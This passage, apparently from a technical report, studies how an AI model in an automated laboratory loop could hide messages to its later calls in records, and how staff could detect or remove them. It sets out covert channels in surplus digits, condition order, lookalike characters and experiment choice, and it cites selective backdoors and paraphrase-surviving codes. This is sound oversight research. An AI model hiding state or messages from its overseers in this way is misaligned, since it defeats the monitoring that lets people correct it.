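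Models that undergo no further training do show a related effect. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examines links between animals and apparently unrelated numbers in such models' outputs. The numbers a model writes may therefore reflect other things in its prompt without being a deliberate message. This could also produce unusual patterns in the screening laboratory's surplus digits.

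### The evidence for laboratory loops

None of these experiments tested whether a model in a laboratory loop, real or simulated, used the record to pass itself hidden messages. GPT-5's project with Ginkgo Bioworks used a real loop but wasn't designed to test this. How far the other results apply to a laboratory loop depends on which of its features those experiments share.

Salem and colleagues' test matches this situation well in some respects. The text comes back unchanged, as it does in a laboratory that copies proposals directly into the record. The same model writes and reads the message, and eight bits is close to what a model needs to track which step it has reached in a plan already in its weights.

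Most of the tests used prose, though, where a hidden message has to fit into sensible sentences. The screening model writes 192 surplus digits in every round, and the chemistry doesn't constrain their values. Three of them are enough to number all 320 combinations of plan and stage. Writing a number into spare digits should be much easier than working it into a paragraph, so the failure rates for prose probably overstate the difficulty.

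How much a model could store in the order of the 96 conditions is harder to judge. Using all 498 bits would require exact arithmetic on enormous numbers, which a model could do easily by running code but would probably get wrong without tools. Without tools, it could still store a smaller amount, for example four bits by choosing which of 16 conditions to list first.

A laboratory record is also much longer than the inputs in these tests. By the last call it holds 1,824 conditions, and a model with no reason to look for a message would have to notice one among thousands of ordinary numbers. In the tests, the model reading the input knew what to look for, or at least that there was something to find. The tests therefore probably overstate how likely a model would be to notice a message in a laboratory, where it is asked only for good experiments.

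Most of the tests also gave the model nothing to gain from the message beyond following its instructions. The loan experiment supplied a real incentive, but through training and with only two steps. None of these results covers a model that trained on long projects with delayed reward and then ran for 20 rounds with frozen weights, which is the case that should worry a laboratory most.

A simulated laboratory could fill part of this gap. Researchers could replace the chemistry with a program, recreate the earlier case of the failing enzyme batch, and remove the raw curves and rationales from the record. If later proposals still took the bad batch into account, the remaining record must have carried that information. The researchers would then need a second set of runs, with the same experiments and results but with random surplus digits and a shuffled order of conditions, to tell a hidden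 message from the traces that honest experiments leave.

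## How can the use of records as memory be detected?

Comparing a model's behaviour on a real record and on an altered copy would work in both real and simulated laboratories, and it may be the best detection method available. Inspecting the record itself for signs of a message is more obvious and takes less effort. It catches carelessly hidden messages, but mathematicians have proved that it can fail completely against carefully hidden ones.

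### The warden and the prisoners

Anwar and colleagues start from the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read them, so they must hide the plan in letters that look innocent. In the screening laboratory, the prisoners are two calls to the same model, the letter is the record, and the warden is the laboratory's staff.

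In 1998, Christian Cachin turned the warden's task into a question of statistics, in what *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes as perhaps the first treatment of steganography using information theory. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of ordinary records and $P_1$ the distribution of records that contain messages. Cachin's measure of security is the relative entropy between them,

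$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_z P_1(z) \ln \frac{P_1(z)}{P_0(z)},$$

where the sum covers every possible record $z$. A scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if this quantity is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose the warden sees one record, which is equally likely to be of either kind. His chance of classifying it correctly is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the limit is 55%, barely better than tossing a coin. But if the 20 rounds are independent and either all or none of them contain messages, the relative entropies add up to 0.4 and the limit rises to about 72%.

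A careless message can make the relative entropy infinite by including something that never appears in ordinary records. Salem and colleagues' main test, for example, used invisible characters to carry the state. If ordinary records never contain such characters, a single one reveals the message.

At the other extreme, the relative entropy is zero and the two distributions are identical, so any test on the text flags the same share of records with messages as of records without them. A test that catches 30% of the records with messages also wrongly flags 30% of those without. Collecting more records or using a faster computer doesn't help.

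Cachin's scheme made the two distributions close but not, in general, equal. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* gives a scheme that makes them exactly equal for sources with finite memory, in which each symbol depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. The number of hidden bits per message also approaches the entropy of the source, which is the maximum possible, so a perfectly hidden message can be long. If the screening model's surplus digits were ordinarily random, a message that looked equally random could fill nearly all 638 bits.

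### Undetectable messages in language models

*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) proves a similar result for text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and separate software draws one at random. Zamir's method replaces the random draws with numbers that depend on a secret key and the message. Each token still comes up with its normal probability, so the quality of the text does not suffer, but someone with the key can recover the message. In one example, Meta's Llama 2 wrote an email asking a professor for an easier exam, with the sender's initials hidden in it as ten bits.

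By the theorem, no efficient observer without the key can tell the altered system from the original, even after choosing many prompts based on earlier answers. An observer is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. This guarantee is a little weaker than Cachin's perfect security, because an observer with unlimited computing power might succeed. The number of hidden bits grows in proportion to the length of the text.

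The proof needs several assumptions:

- The sender and the reader share a secret key.
- Pseudorandom functions exist, meaning functions whose outputs nobody can efficiently distinguish from random numbers. Cryptographers routinely assume this.
- The sender controls the random draws.
- The text is unpredictable enough, and the unpredictability is spread fairly evenly through it.
- Nobody edits the text before the reader receives it.

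A model that proposes experiments doesn't meet all of these conditions, because the laboratory's or model provider's software samples the tokens. The theorem therefore applies more to what a dishonest operator could do than to what a model could do by itself. Any laboratory that can run a copy of the model would also have access to a key stored in the weights, even if nobody there could read it.

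Zamir also points out that nobody can undetectably hide a message in the output of a deterministic model, because an observer could run the original model on the same prompt and see that the text was different. But this assumes that a clean original exists. If training has taught the screening model to leave messages, the laboratory has only the version that leaves them. Even if staff made it deterministic, they would have no clean model to compare it with.

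Anwar and colleagues raise the same difficulty about Cachin's criterion. To learn what ordinary output looks like, staff would first have to know which outputs are free of messages, which is what they wanted to find out from the test. Staff could use a different model's output as the standard, but normal writing varies a lot between models and training methods.

### What inspection can still find

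Most messages will not be perfectly hidden, and Salem and colleagues recommend continuous statistical checks on model outputs to find them. By the last call, the screening laboratory's record contains 3,648 surplus digits. If they were random, each digit from 0 to 9 would appear about 365 times, with a standard deviation of 18. A digit that appeared 450 times would be 4.7 standard deviations above the average, which is very unlikely by chance.

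An honest record can fail this test too, because people and models tend to choose round numbers. In the three-call plan described earlier, the model's last proposal used concentrations from 3.4 to 4.9 in steps of 0.1. Written to four digits, all of these end in two zeros. In a design like that, random-looking digits would be suspicious. Staff therefore need to compare the digits with what the design calls for, not with pure chance. They can check the order in the same way. A list with additives in alphabetical order and concentrations from low to high follows an obvious rule, while a list in no apparent order could carry a message in its order.

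Staff could also check whether the digits in one round help to predict the model's choices in the next. But 20 rounds provide little data for this, and testing each of the 192 surplus digits separately at the usual 5% level would produce about ten false alarms on average.

Short messages are the hardest to find by inspection. The three digits needed to record the model's plan and stage would hardly change any count among 192.

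Asking another model whether a record looks suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. Anwar and colleagues note that such a model can miss hidden messages that look normal and flag text that looks strange only because of harmless side effects of training. They quote some oddly worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at a code.

Models may also be able to hide information in their records. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) finds that models learn to hide given values in innocent-looking text more easily than they learn to reason step by step inside such text. A model that can reason in private needs only the easier skill to use a laboratory record as hidden memory.

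### Swapping the record

A test of use doesn't require anyone to know what ordinary records look like. The simple version described earlier replaced only the surplus digits. In a full record-swap test, staff would also change the order and wording. They would take four steps:

1. Copy the real record as it stood before a particular round, for example round 9.
2. Make a second version with the same science. Keep every mixture and its measurement, but replace the surplus digits with others that the dispenser would treat identically, shuffle the conditions within each round and restate the rationales in different words.
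3. Run the frozen model many times on each version, with the same instructions and settings.
4. Compare the two sets of proposals, without carrying out any of the experiments.

Staff should decide in advance what they will compare, such as how often the model proposes to vary the salt. They should also check that the restated rationales keep every fact, since a missing fact could be a legitimate reason for the proposals to change.

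Statelessness makes this test practical. A memoryless model reads each copy of the record as if for the first time, so the runs are independent and it can't learn from the repetition that it is being tested. A chemist asked the same question hundreds of times would remember the earlier answers and soon suspect a test. An agent with its own memory would also change after the first run, unless staff could reset it. A copy of the model also has the same weights as the original, so it shares any code that they contain.

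### How many runs are needed

Because the model's proposals are partly random, one run on each version would show very little. Suppose the model proposes to vary the salt in 60% of runs with the real record and 50% with the altered one. The standard formula for the number of runs per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two proportions, and the $z$ values set how reliable the test is. At 5% significance, the test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no difference, which makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ equal to 1.96. At 80% power, it detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time, which makes $z_\beta$ equal to 0.84. The result is

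$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.1^2} \approx 385,$$

or 770 runs in total. Testing the record before each of rounds 2 to 20 would take 14,630 runs. A shift from 50% to 55% is much harder to detect and needs about 1,560 runs per version, while a shift from 50% to 90% needs fewer than 20.

Comparing many features increases the risk of a false alarm. If staff compared 20 independent features of the proposals at 5% significance, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one difference by luck. They could correct for this by requiring 0.25% significance for each feature, which would raise the number of runs per version from 385 to about 730.

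A list of 96 mixtures is also more complicated than a yes-or-no answer. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a more general test of whether a change to the input alters a model's output. The test samples many outputs for each version of the input and compares the two groups by similarity of meaning. It works on any model whose outputs staff can sample, and it controls the error rate when there are several changes to test. It also reports the size of the effect, which matters because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

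### When a difference is harmless

A significant difference may come from a message or only from the model's sensitivity to irrelevant details. Testing many altered versions instead of one helps to distinguish these explanations. If the real surplus digits are arbitrary, they should affect the model about as much as any other arbitrary digits. If staff made 99 altered versions and nothing were special about the real record, it would lead to more salt experiments than all of them only 1% of the time. At 385 runs for each of the 100 records, the test would take 38,500 runs.

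The comparison is fair only if the altered digits resemble the ones the model normally writes. For example, a model that usually writes round numbers might respond differently to random digits only because they are unusual. Staff could reduce this problem by shuffling the existing surplus digits among the conditions, which keeps the number of zeros and fives the same. If they still find a difference, they can change the digits, order and wording one at a time to find which one causes it.

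Salem and colleagues suggest a variant in which testers replace some of a model's input with text from another model and measure how the first model's behaviour changes. They would repeat such tests periodically after deployment, because a model that keeps reading its own outputs may reach states that no earlier test covered.

In the screening laboratory, a model from another family could write up the same 96 conditions with its own order, surplus digits and rationale. The result would look more natural than a record with random changes. The other model could also choose the experiments, which would remove any message in the choice. But staff would have to run or simulate the new experiments, and the different results might change the next proposal for good scientific reasons. The screening model might also react to the other model's style. Substitutes from several families would help show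 whether it responds the same way to all unfamiliar records.

### Who benefits from the message

Anwar and colleagues give the same message to two models and compare how much it helps each of them, whereas the record-swap test gives one model two versions of a record. The Receiver may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. An auditor sets both of them a task with a known correct answer.

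Let $Z$ be the message, $X$ the background information, $Y$ the correct answer, and $U$ the best average score that a reader can achieve. The information that the Receiver can use is its improvement from seeing the message:

$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X).$$

The same formula gives $I_{\text{sen}}$ for the Sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference,

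$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}},$$

and a positive gap counts as steganography. Dividing the gap by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives a normalised version with a maximum of one.

In the earlier example of the failing enzyme batch, the model saw the raw curves only in round 4, but the staff kept them and know that the batch was going bad. Suppose the staff ask both readers about the batch, and each is right 50% of the time without the model's later proposals. With the proposals, the Receiver is right 90% of the time and the Sentinel 55%. Their improvements are 40 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 35 points and the normalised gap is 0.875.

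This measure depends on how useful a message is, regardless of its length or how strange it looks. A single important bit can produce a large gap, but a useless message produces none, however long it is. The measure can also detect messages that are perfectly secure by Cachin's criterion, because it uses the readers' decisions as evidence.

Anwar and colleagues show that the older theory is a special case. If the task is to decide whether a text contains a message, and the Receiver always knows the answer, the normalised gap is $1 - \text{TV}$. TV is the total variation distance, which is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that never overlap, so a perfectly hidden message has a normalised gap of one.

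### Testing the measure

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the gap changes as expected by training small models to track coin flips using codewords in place of "heads" and "tails". The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had been trained with none of the Receiver's four codewords and 0.29 when it had been trained with two. It was close to zero when the Sentinel and Receiver were the same model. In a related test, giving the Sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap because the Sentinel began to work out the code.

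When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they could partly read a cipher written by a related model. A laboratory would therefore do better to choose a Sentinel from a different model family, provided it is about equally capable.

In a larger test, the team used the loan task from Farquhar and colleagues' experiment and trained models to mark the applicant's nationality in six ways. Two used formatting, two used wording and two used the meaning of the summary. The Receiver made the correct decision every time, while the Sentinel was right between 48% and 74% of the time across the six methods. Part of the largest gap arose because the Sentinel had trained on short summaries and did no better than chance on long, analytical ones. When the Sentinel rewrote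 each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

Anwar and colleagues also ran a version in which reinforcement learning taught a small model to convey the correct decision through tone. The trained model and an untrained copy both reached about 88% accuracy from the summaries, and the untrained copy actually gained more from them. There was no positive gap, because any capable model could read the tone. (Farquhar and colleagues' model gained its advantage over outside readers only after longer training.)

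This result shows a limit of the measure in a laboratory. An optimistic or gloomy tone in a rationale could pass information from one call to the next without producing a gap, if other models can interpret the tone too. A record-swap test could still detect this if the person restating the rationale made its tone neutral.

### Messages that wait

The gap is useful only if auditors can show the message to both readers, observe the responses safely, and see the message take effect during the test. A laboratory easily meets the first two conditions, since staff can copy the record and read proposals without running them. The third is harder to meet, because both the gap and the record swap can miss a message that takes effect only in a later round.

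The backdoor that Salem and colleagues built shows how selective such behaviour can be. It was meant to act only when all eight bits of its hidden state were set. With GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, it activated 99.1% of the time when all eight were set and 0.2% of the time otherwise. A tester who tried random states would find the right one only once in 256 attempts on average, and someone who didn't know the code couldn't construct the states at all.

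Suppose a message affects the screening model's proposals in only 1% of possible records. If staff tested 19 independent records, there would be an 83% chance that none of them was affected. To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected record, they would need to test 299. At 770 runs per record, that would take about 230,000 runs, and most of the records would have to be simulated.

Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of test questions, there can be a message that helps with none of them but helps with a question not on the list. A message can also be useless until the reader learns some further fact, so a test that omits the fact will miss the message. Adding questions still helps, because each one rules out some messages that would otherwise pass. The questions should match specific dangers, and the test records should be as realistic as possible.

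The question can greatly change the result. In one experiment, researchers put the words of some reasoning into a cipher but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero for finding the answer to a maths problem, but large for spotting remarks about being under evaluation.

A model might also deliberately do badly on the test, though Anwar and colleagues argue that using several Sentinels or keeping their identities secret would make this harder.

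### Messages in the science itself

The basic record-swap test cannot detect a message encoded in the choice of experiments, because both versions of the record contain the same experiments and results. By the earlier estimate, up to 10 bits per round could pass undetected this way.

The steganographic gap could help, since it detected both encodings that used the meaning of the loan summaries. Staff could show the Receiver and Sentinel the model's experiments and ask about something that the measurements don't reveal. If only the Receiver's answers improved, the choice of experiments would contain information that the Sentinel could not see.

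But honest experiments also reveal facts about earlier rounds, as the acidity map did in the three-call plan. Any competent reader could guess that the mapped additive had won the screen, but a copy of the model might infer more because it has the same habits. Suppose the model tests the runner-up whenever the best additive is expensive. From a map of additive D, a copy might infer that a more expensive additive had won, while the Sentinel would assume that D had. The gap would be positive even though nobody had hidden anything.

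Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap can't distinguish deliberate hiding from an accidental advantage like this one. They suggest trying several Sentinels of increasing ability, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. The Sentinel in this example lacks knowledge of the model's habits, not ability, so staff could first let it study some of the model's past projects. If the gap then closed, staff would have learned how the model's ordinary choices pass information to its later calls.

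## What does cleaning or paraphrasing the records remove?

If software sorts the 96 conditions in every record, it removes any message hidden in their order, even if the laboratory doesn't know whether there was one. This matters because messages can appear in unexpected places. In Tailor and colleagues' experiments, hundreds of texts carried messages in patterns of wording that the instructions had not specified.

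Sorting and rounding remove nearly all the room for messages in the screening laboratory's record. Paraphrasing is less reliable and can damage the science.

### Why cleaning works without detection

Let $M$ be a hidden message, $R$ the record that contains it, and $R'$ the cleaned record. The cleaning software sees only $R$, so for anyone who already has $R$, the cleaned version adds nothing about $M$. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the two records together reveal about $M$ in two ways:

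$$I(M;R) + I(M;R' \mid R) = I(M;R') + I(M;R \mid R').$$

The second term on the left is zero, and the second term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

$$I(M;R') \le I(M;R).$$

This result, the data processing inequality, holds for any kind of cleaning and any code. It shows that cleaning cannot add information about the message, but not that cleaning removes any, because cleaning that changes nothing would also satisfy it.

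The earlier counting argument gives a second limit, since a cleaned record with only $N$ possible forms can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the same count to limit what a language model can pass to other software. A fixed program sits between the model and the software and accepts only values from a declared list. A field with four permitted values can carry at most two bits, and engineers can calculate this without studying the model.

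Both limits assume that everything the model reads has gone through the cleaning software. A message in a file name, an error log or a forgotten copy of the original could bypass the software. The inequality also covers only messages already in the record. If the cleaning software is itself a language model, it could add a new one.

### Invisible characters and canonical form

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a filter for text that an AI agent sends out. Its first stage removes features with no legitimate use, such as invisible characters and variations in the order of named fields, so operators can run it on everything. Later stages standardise spacing and punctuation, then use fixed rules to standardise synonyms and contractions. A language model can also reword the text.

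The earlier estimate of 1,160 bits per round did not include invisible characters, and a model could add as many of those as fit. Lookalike characters add more room. The "micro" sign in a unit such as µM has two computer codes that look the same in most fonts, so a free choice between them for 96 concentrations would hold 96 bits. Salem and colleagues warn that stripping every invisible character can break legitimate formatting, but this matters little for a record of numbers and English sentences. In their test, stripping the invisible characters removed the messages completely, and so did paraphrasing, because the rewriting model produced new text without those characters.

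The next step is to put the record into canonical form, which allows only one way of writing any given content. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a short status report that an agent could write in several equivalent ways, by reordering the fields, renaming them or adding optional ones. A checking program accepts only one version.

In the screening laboratory, software would sort the conditions by additive and then by concentration, convert every concentration to the same unit, and round it to the two digits that the dispenser can deliver. Each set of conditions would then have only one written form, so the layout and digits would carry no information beyond which conditions the model chose. Sorting and rounding leave about 25 bits, as calculated earlier.

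Sometimes the order of the wells has scientific meaning. For example, wells at the edge of a plate can lose more liquid to evaporation, which changes the measured rate. The laboratory could assign the wells at random and record the positions. Later calls to the model could then correct for evaporation, but the model would not have chosen the positions.

Rounding must match what the equipment did. In the three-call plan described earlier, the model searched around the peak with 16 concentrations from 3.4 to 4.9 units. If the software rounded these to whole units, the ten concentrations from 3.5 to 4.4 would all become 4. In a later call, the model would receive ten different reaction rates for what looked like one concentration, and would probably mistake the real peak at 4.1 for measurement noise.

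### Rewording the rationale

Of the remaining 25 bits, 15 are for the five-sentence rationale and 10 are for the choice of experiments. To remove the first 15, another system paraphrases the rationale, which should destroy any message that depended on the original wording.

In an early experiment, paraphrasing almost always left less than two bits of hidden information per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte of text. For *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) wrote programs that hid random messages in answers to ordinary instructions and maths questions. They expected the programs to hide messages better than a model could by itself, because the programs could call language models any number of times. GPT-3.5 then reworded the answers, and a decoder tried to recover the messages.

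Roger and Greenblatt were worried about models hiding long chains of reasoning, and three bits per kilobyte is too little for that. Marking a plan takes far fewer bits than hidden reasoning does. The screening model's rationale is about half a kilobyte, so at the same rate 1.5 bits would survive paraphrasing in each round, and six rounds could carry the 8.3 bits needed to record the model's place among 16 plans.

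Salem and colleagues cite *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2024) as showing that agents could collude even under paraphrasing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reports that Mathew and colleagues systematically tested many paraphrasers.

Newer tests suggest that survival depends mainly on where the message is. Anwar and colleagues reworded loan summaries in which a model had marked the applicant's nationality in six ways. They gave the rewriting model either mild instructions, which told it to keep every detail, or aggressive ones, which told it to disrupt every possible hiding place while preserving the meaning. They then measured how often a model trained on the code made the correct loan decision:

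| Where the mark was | Original | Mild rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first method | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second method | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first method | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second method | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first method | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%, so mild rewording fully removed only one of the six marks. It left the first formatting mark, a difference in heading style, intact, although a few lines of ordinary code could have put all the headings in one style. Paraphrasing is a poor substitute for canonical form, which a laboratory should use first.

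These were simple codes that the researchers had taught the model. Anwar and colleagues note that codes a model develops for itself during training might be noisier and easier to destroy.

Salem and colleagues tested more directly whether messages carried by meaning survive paraphrasing. They paraphrased the 100 replies in which GPT-5.2 had encoded eight supplied bits in the content. All eight bits were correct in 98% of the replies before paraphrasing and 95% after. Stripping invisible characters made no difference because the replies contained none. However, such messages are harder for models to write, as described earlier.

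Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, stored messages in the kind of reasoning that each step of a solution used. They tested four open-weight models on maths problems and graduate-level science questions. The messages averaged about four to six bits. In the main test, the same model wrote, paraphrased and read each text. After ordinary paraphrasing, the models recovered 30% to 86% of the messages in the maths solutions without error, depending on the model, and 89% to 99% of those in the science answers.

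They also tested messages marked by set phrases, which paraphrasing should destroy. These survived less often in every case, but 76% to 90% still survived in the science answers. Paraphrasing's success in 2023 therefore doesn't guarantee that a modern rewriting model will remove even messages that depend on wording.

Paraphrasing worked better when Zhou and May told the rewriting model which kind of reasoning carried the message and asked it to flatten that feature. In tests of three models on the science questions, the share of messages that survived fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, to between 20% and 41%. But this method requires the defender to know where to look, which gives up the main advantage of cleaning. A model could also repeat its message. If each copy had an independent 20% chance of surviving, at least one of five copies would survive 67% of the time, though a later call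 would still have to recognise which copy was intact.

### Damage to the science

In Anwar and colleagues' experiment, the aggressive rewording instructions removed more marks than the mild ones, but they also changed the facts more often. For each type of mark, a judging model compared 100 summaries with their reworded versions. It rated the content as preserved in 97% of cases after mild rewording and 84% after aggressive rewording. Aggressive rewording damaged between 12% and 24% of the summaries, depending on the type of mark.

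Some errors were serious. Annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, which made them 12 times too high. Twelve years became "a decade and a half". Other exact figures turned into vague descriptions or disappeared.

The errors also pushed decisions toward acceptance. Anwar and colleagues reworded 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden marks and gave them to a model that had never learned any code. Aggressive rewording raised its accuracy from 71% to 74% on applications it should have accepted, but lowered it from 67% to 59% on those it should have rejected, because the rewording had blurred the high expenses and negative cash flow that justified rejection. In a laboratory, repeated rewording could similarly soften the warnings in a rationale, making the model too confident about a poor additive in later calls.

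A unit error could do more damage than a vague phrase. Suppose the rationale includes a warning that additive C clogs the dispenser above 5 millimolar, and the rewriting model changes this to 5 micromolar, a limit 1,000 times lower. The best mixture found so far contains 4.1 millimolar of C, so a later call that used the false limit would abandon it. To prevent this, ordinary software could remove the numbers and units before paraphrasing and put them back afterwards.

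Paraphrasing can also shorten long texts. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied paraphrasing as a way to clean one model's text before training another model on it. When the rewriting model restated a long maths solution in one pass, its version was often much shorter than the original. The researchers therefore split the solutions into pieces of about 1,400 characters, but rewording still reduced the trained model's mathematical ability, probably because it overwrote useful habits of reasoning. The screening laboratory has about 9,500 characters of rationale by the last round, so it should reword each round's five sentences separately.

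The laboratory should also reword each rationale only once. If it paraphrased the whole record again before every call, the first rationale would go through 19 rewrites by round 20. Assuming independent errors, the rationale would have a 56% chance of containing no errors at the mild instructions' error rate of 3%, and less than a 4% chance at the aggressive instructions' rate of 16%.

Researchers have also proposed paraphrasing as a test. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses requiring a model to behave about the same and perform about as well when a paraphraser rewords its reasoning. Passing suggests that the model isn't relying on reasoning people cannot read, provided the paraphrasing is thorough enough. But models without special training can do moderately worse on reworded text even when they don't rely on such reasoning.

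Anwar and colleagues make a stronger objection to a related test, which trains one copy of a model on original reasoning and another on paraphrased reasoning. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a message or damaged useful content. If both do equally well, there may have been no message, or the message may have survived the paraphrasing. A laboratory that compared its model's proposals before and after paraphrasing the records would face the same ambiguity, so a good result would not justify skipping the record-swap tests described earlier.

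The laboratory should keep the original record where the model cannot read it. Staff need it to correct errors and to test the surplus digits, which cleaning removes. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* adds that a model might openly mention something true and important that its reasoning did not need. A paraphraser could leave this out, and an inspector who read only the cleaned version would then miss it.

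### Choosing the rewriter

The model that wrote the rationale is the worst choice for rewording it. Another copy of it has the same habits, so it might recognise a hidden message and reproduce it in new words, or add a message of its own. The choice of model could matter a lot, since one model in Tailor and colleagues' experiments read nearly all the messages in a set of texts and the other two read few.

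Roger and Greenblatt recommend paraphrasing with a weaker, trusted model that cannot read hidden messages well enough to preserve them. They used GPT-3.5 to reword GPT-4's answers, which added only about 5% to the cost at 2023 prices. Quality barely changed on the maths questions but fell by 8% on the open-ended instructions.

A weak model can fail at paraphrasing in two ways. It may suspect that a detail hides a message but be unable to replace it, as when a piece of code contains a large prime number and the model cannot produce another suitable prime. Or it may not understand the text well enough to know what it can change. Roger and Greenblatt's example is a program in which only an expert could tell whether two steps can safely be swapped. A laboratory rationale that says to add the salt before the enzyme presents the same difficulty, because the order might affect the chemistry or might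 be arbitrary. Roger and Greenblatt expected scientific text to be harder to paraphrase than their test material and thought it might need reliable standardisation.

Rewriting the records with another developer's model does not always remove more messages. When Zhou and May switched to one, the share of messages that survived in the maths solutions fell by 38 percentage points for one writing model but rose by 11 and 29 points for two others. On the science questions, the share changed by no more than about nine points. Staff should therefore test a candidate rewriting model on records in which they have planted messages, rather than trust it because it comes from another company.

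Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap measures how much a reader gains from knowing the code, so it should close if paraphrasing removes the message. For the two marks carried by meaning, aggressive rewording changed the gap little, from 48 points to 42 for the first and from 28 to 30 for the second.

They also trained a small model to rewrite reasoning that contained codewords. The training rewarded it for closing the gap and penalised it for changing the answers of the model that knew the code. This nearly eliminated the gap, largely by making the hidden information usable by the outside reader. Rewriting may suit a laboratory better than deletion, because staff could then read and check a hidden finding, such as one about a bad enzyme batch.

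*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* warns that if a paraphraser is used while a model trains, the model may learn codes that survive paraphrasing. One possible response is to use a very different paraphraser in deployment, in the hope that codes that get past the first will not get past the second.

The rewriting model may also leave traces of itself in the records. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), faithful paraphrases passed some of the rewriting model's preferences to another model that trained on them. The effect was strong for two of the five preferences tested, weak for two and not significant for the fifth. Like the subliminal learning described earlier, this effect matters only to laboratories that retrain their models on old records.

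### Removing free text altogether

The surest way to clean the rationale is to withhold it from the model. Software could replace it with a summary generated from the cleaned data, such as "additive C gave the highest average rate in round 1". The summary depends only on fields the model can already see, so it adds no information about a hidden message. Staff would still receive the original sentences.

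| Cleaning so far | Bits left per round |
|---|---|
| Invisible and lookalike characters removed | About 1,160 |
| Conditions sorted | About 660 |
| Concentrations rounded | About 25 |
| Rationale paraphrased | Between 10 and 25 |
| Rationale replaced by a generated summary | About 10 |

Zhou and May looked at a similar measure, forbidding written reasoning altogether. Accuracy fell by 20 to 33 points on the science questions and 28 to 43 points on the maths. The screening laboratory would lose less, because the model would lose only what it had written in earlier rounds and could still reason privately before each proposal.

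Losing what earlier calls wrote could still matter. In GPT-5's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, software could have calculated from the data that copies of the same mixture varied widely, but it could not have generated GPT-5's suggestions for new reagents. In the earlier example, the model would also have no sign of the failing enzyme batch if the raw curves were gone and the only warning was in the rationale. To keep that warning, staff could add a field for the condition of each batch, with a few permitted values. They could also act on a suggestion themselves, though adding a new reagent to the menu would reveal to later calls something about what an earlier call had written.

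### Messages that are part of the meaning

Let $S$ be the scientific content of a record, and suppose the message is a function of it, $M = \phi(S)$. If cleaning preserves all of $S$, a reader can recover $S$ from the cleaned record and then apply $\phi$ to obtain $M$. In that case

$$I(M;R') = H(M),$$

so the whole message survives. This explains why perfect paraphrasing could not have removed the messages in meaning that Salem and colleagues tested. A better paraphraser preserves such messages more reliably, because it makes fewer mistakes about the content.

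After staff remove the rationale, the screening laboratory's record still carries 10 bits in the choice of experiments, enough to mark the model's place in a plan. Staff could remove those bits only by concealing or falsifying which mixtures the laboratory tested, and the model could then no longer learn from the results on its next call.

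## Can the choice of experiments be kept free of messages?

Cleaning has to leave the choice of experiments in the record, but the laboratory can limit how much of that choice the model makes. If outside software picks at random from the 1,000 near-equal sets of mixtures assumed earlier, the model can send almost none of the 10 bits per round through its choice, and the laboratory loses very little information about the chemistry.

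### How to score an experiment

The usual score for an experiment is its expected information gain. *BoxingGym* (2025), a set of tests for AI systems that design experiments, defines it as

$$\text{EIG}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid d)}\big[H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, d)]\big],$$

where $d$ is the experiment, $y$ its outcome and $\theta$ the unknown theory. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the theory before the experiment, subtracts the uncertainty afterwards, and averages over the possible outcomes. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) credits the idea to Lindley (1956) and notes that the result equals the mutual information between theory and outcome.

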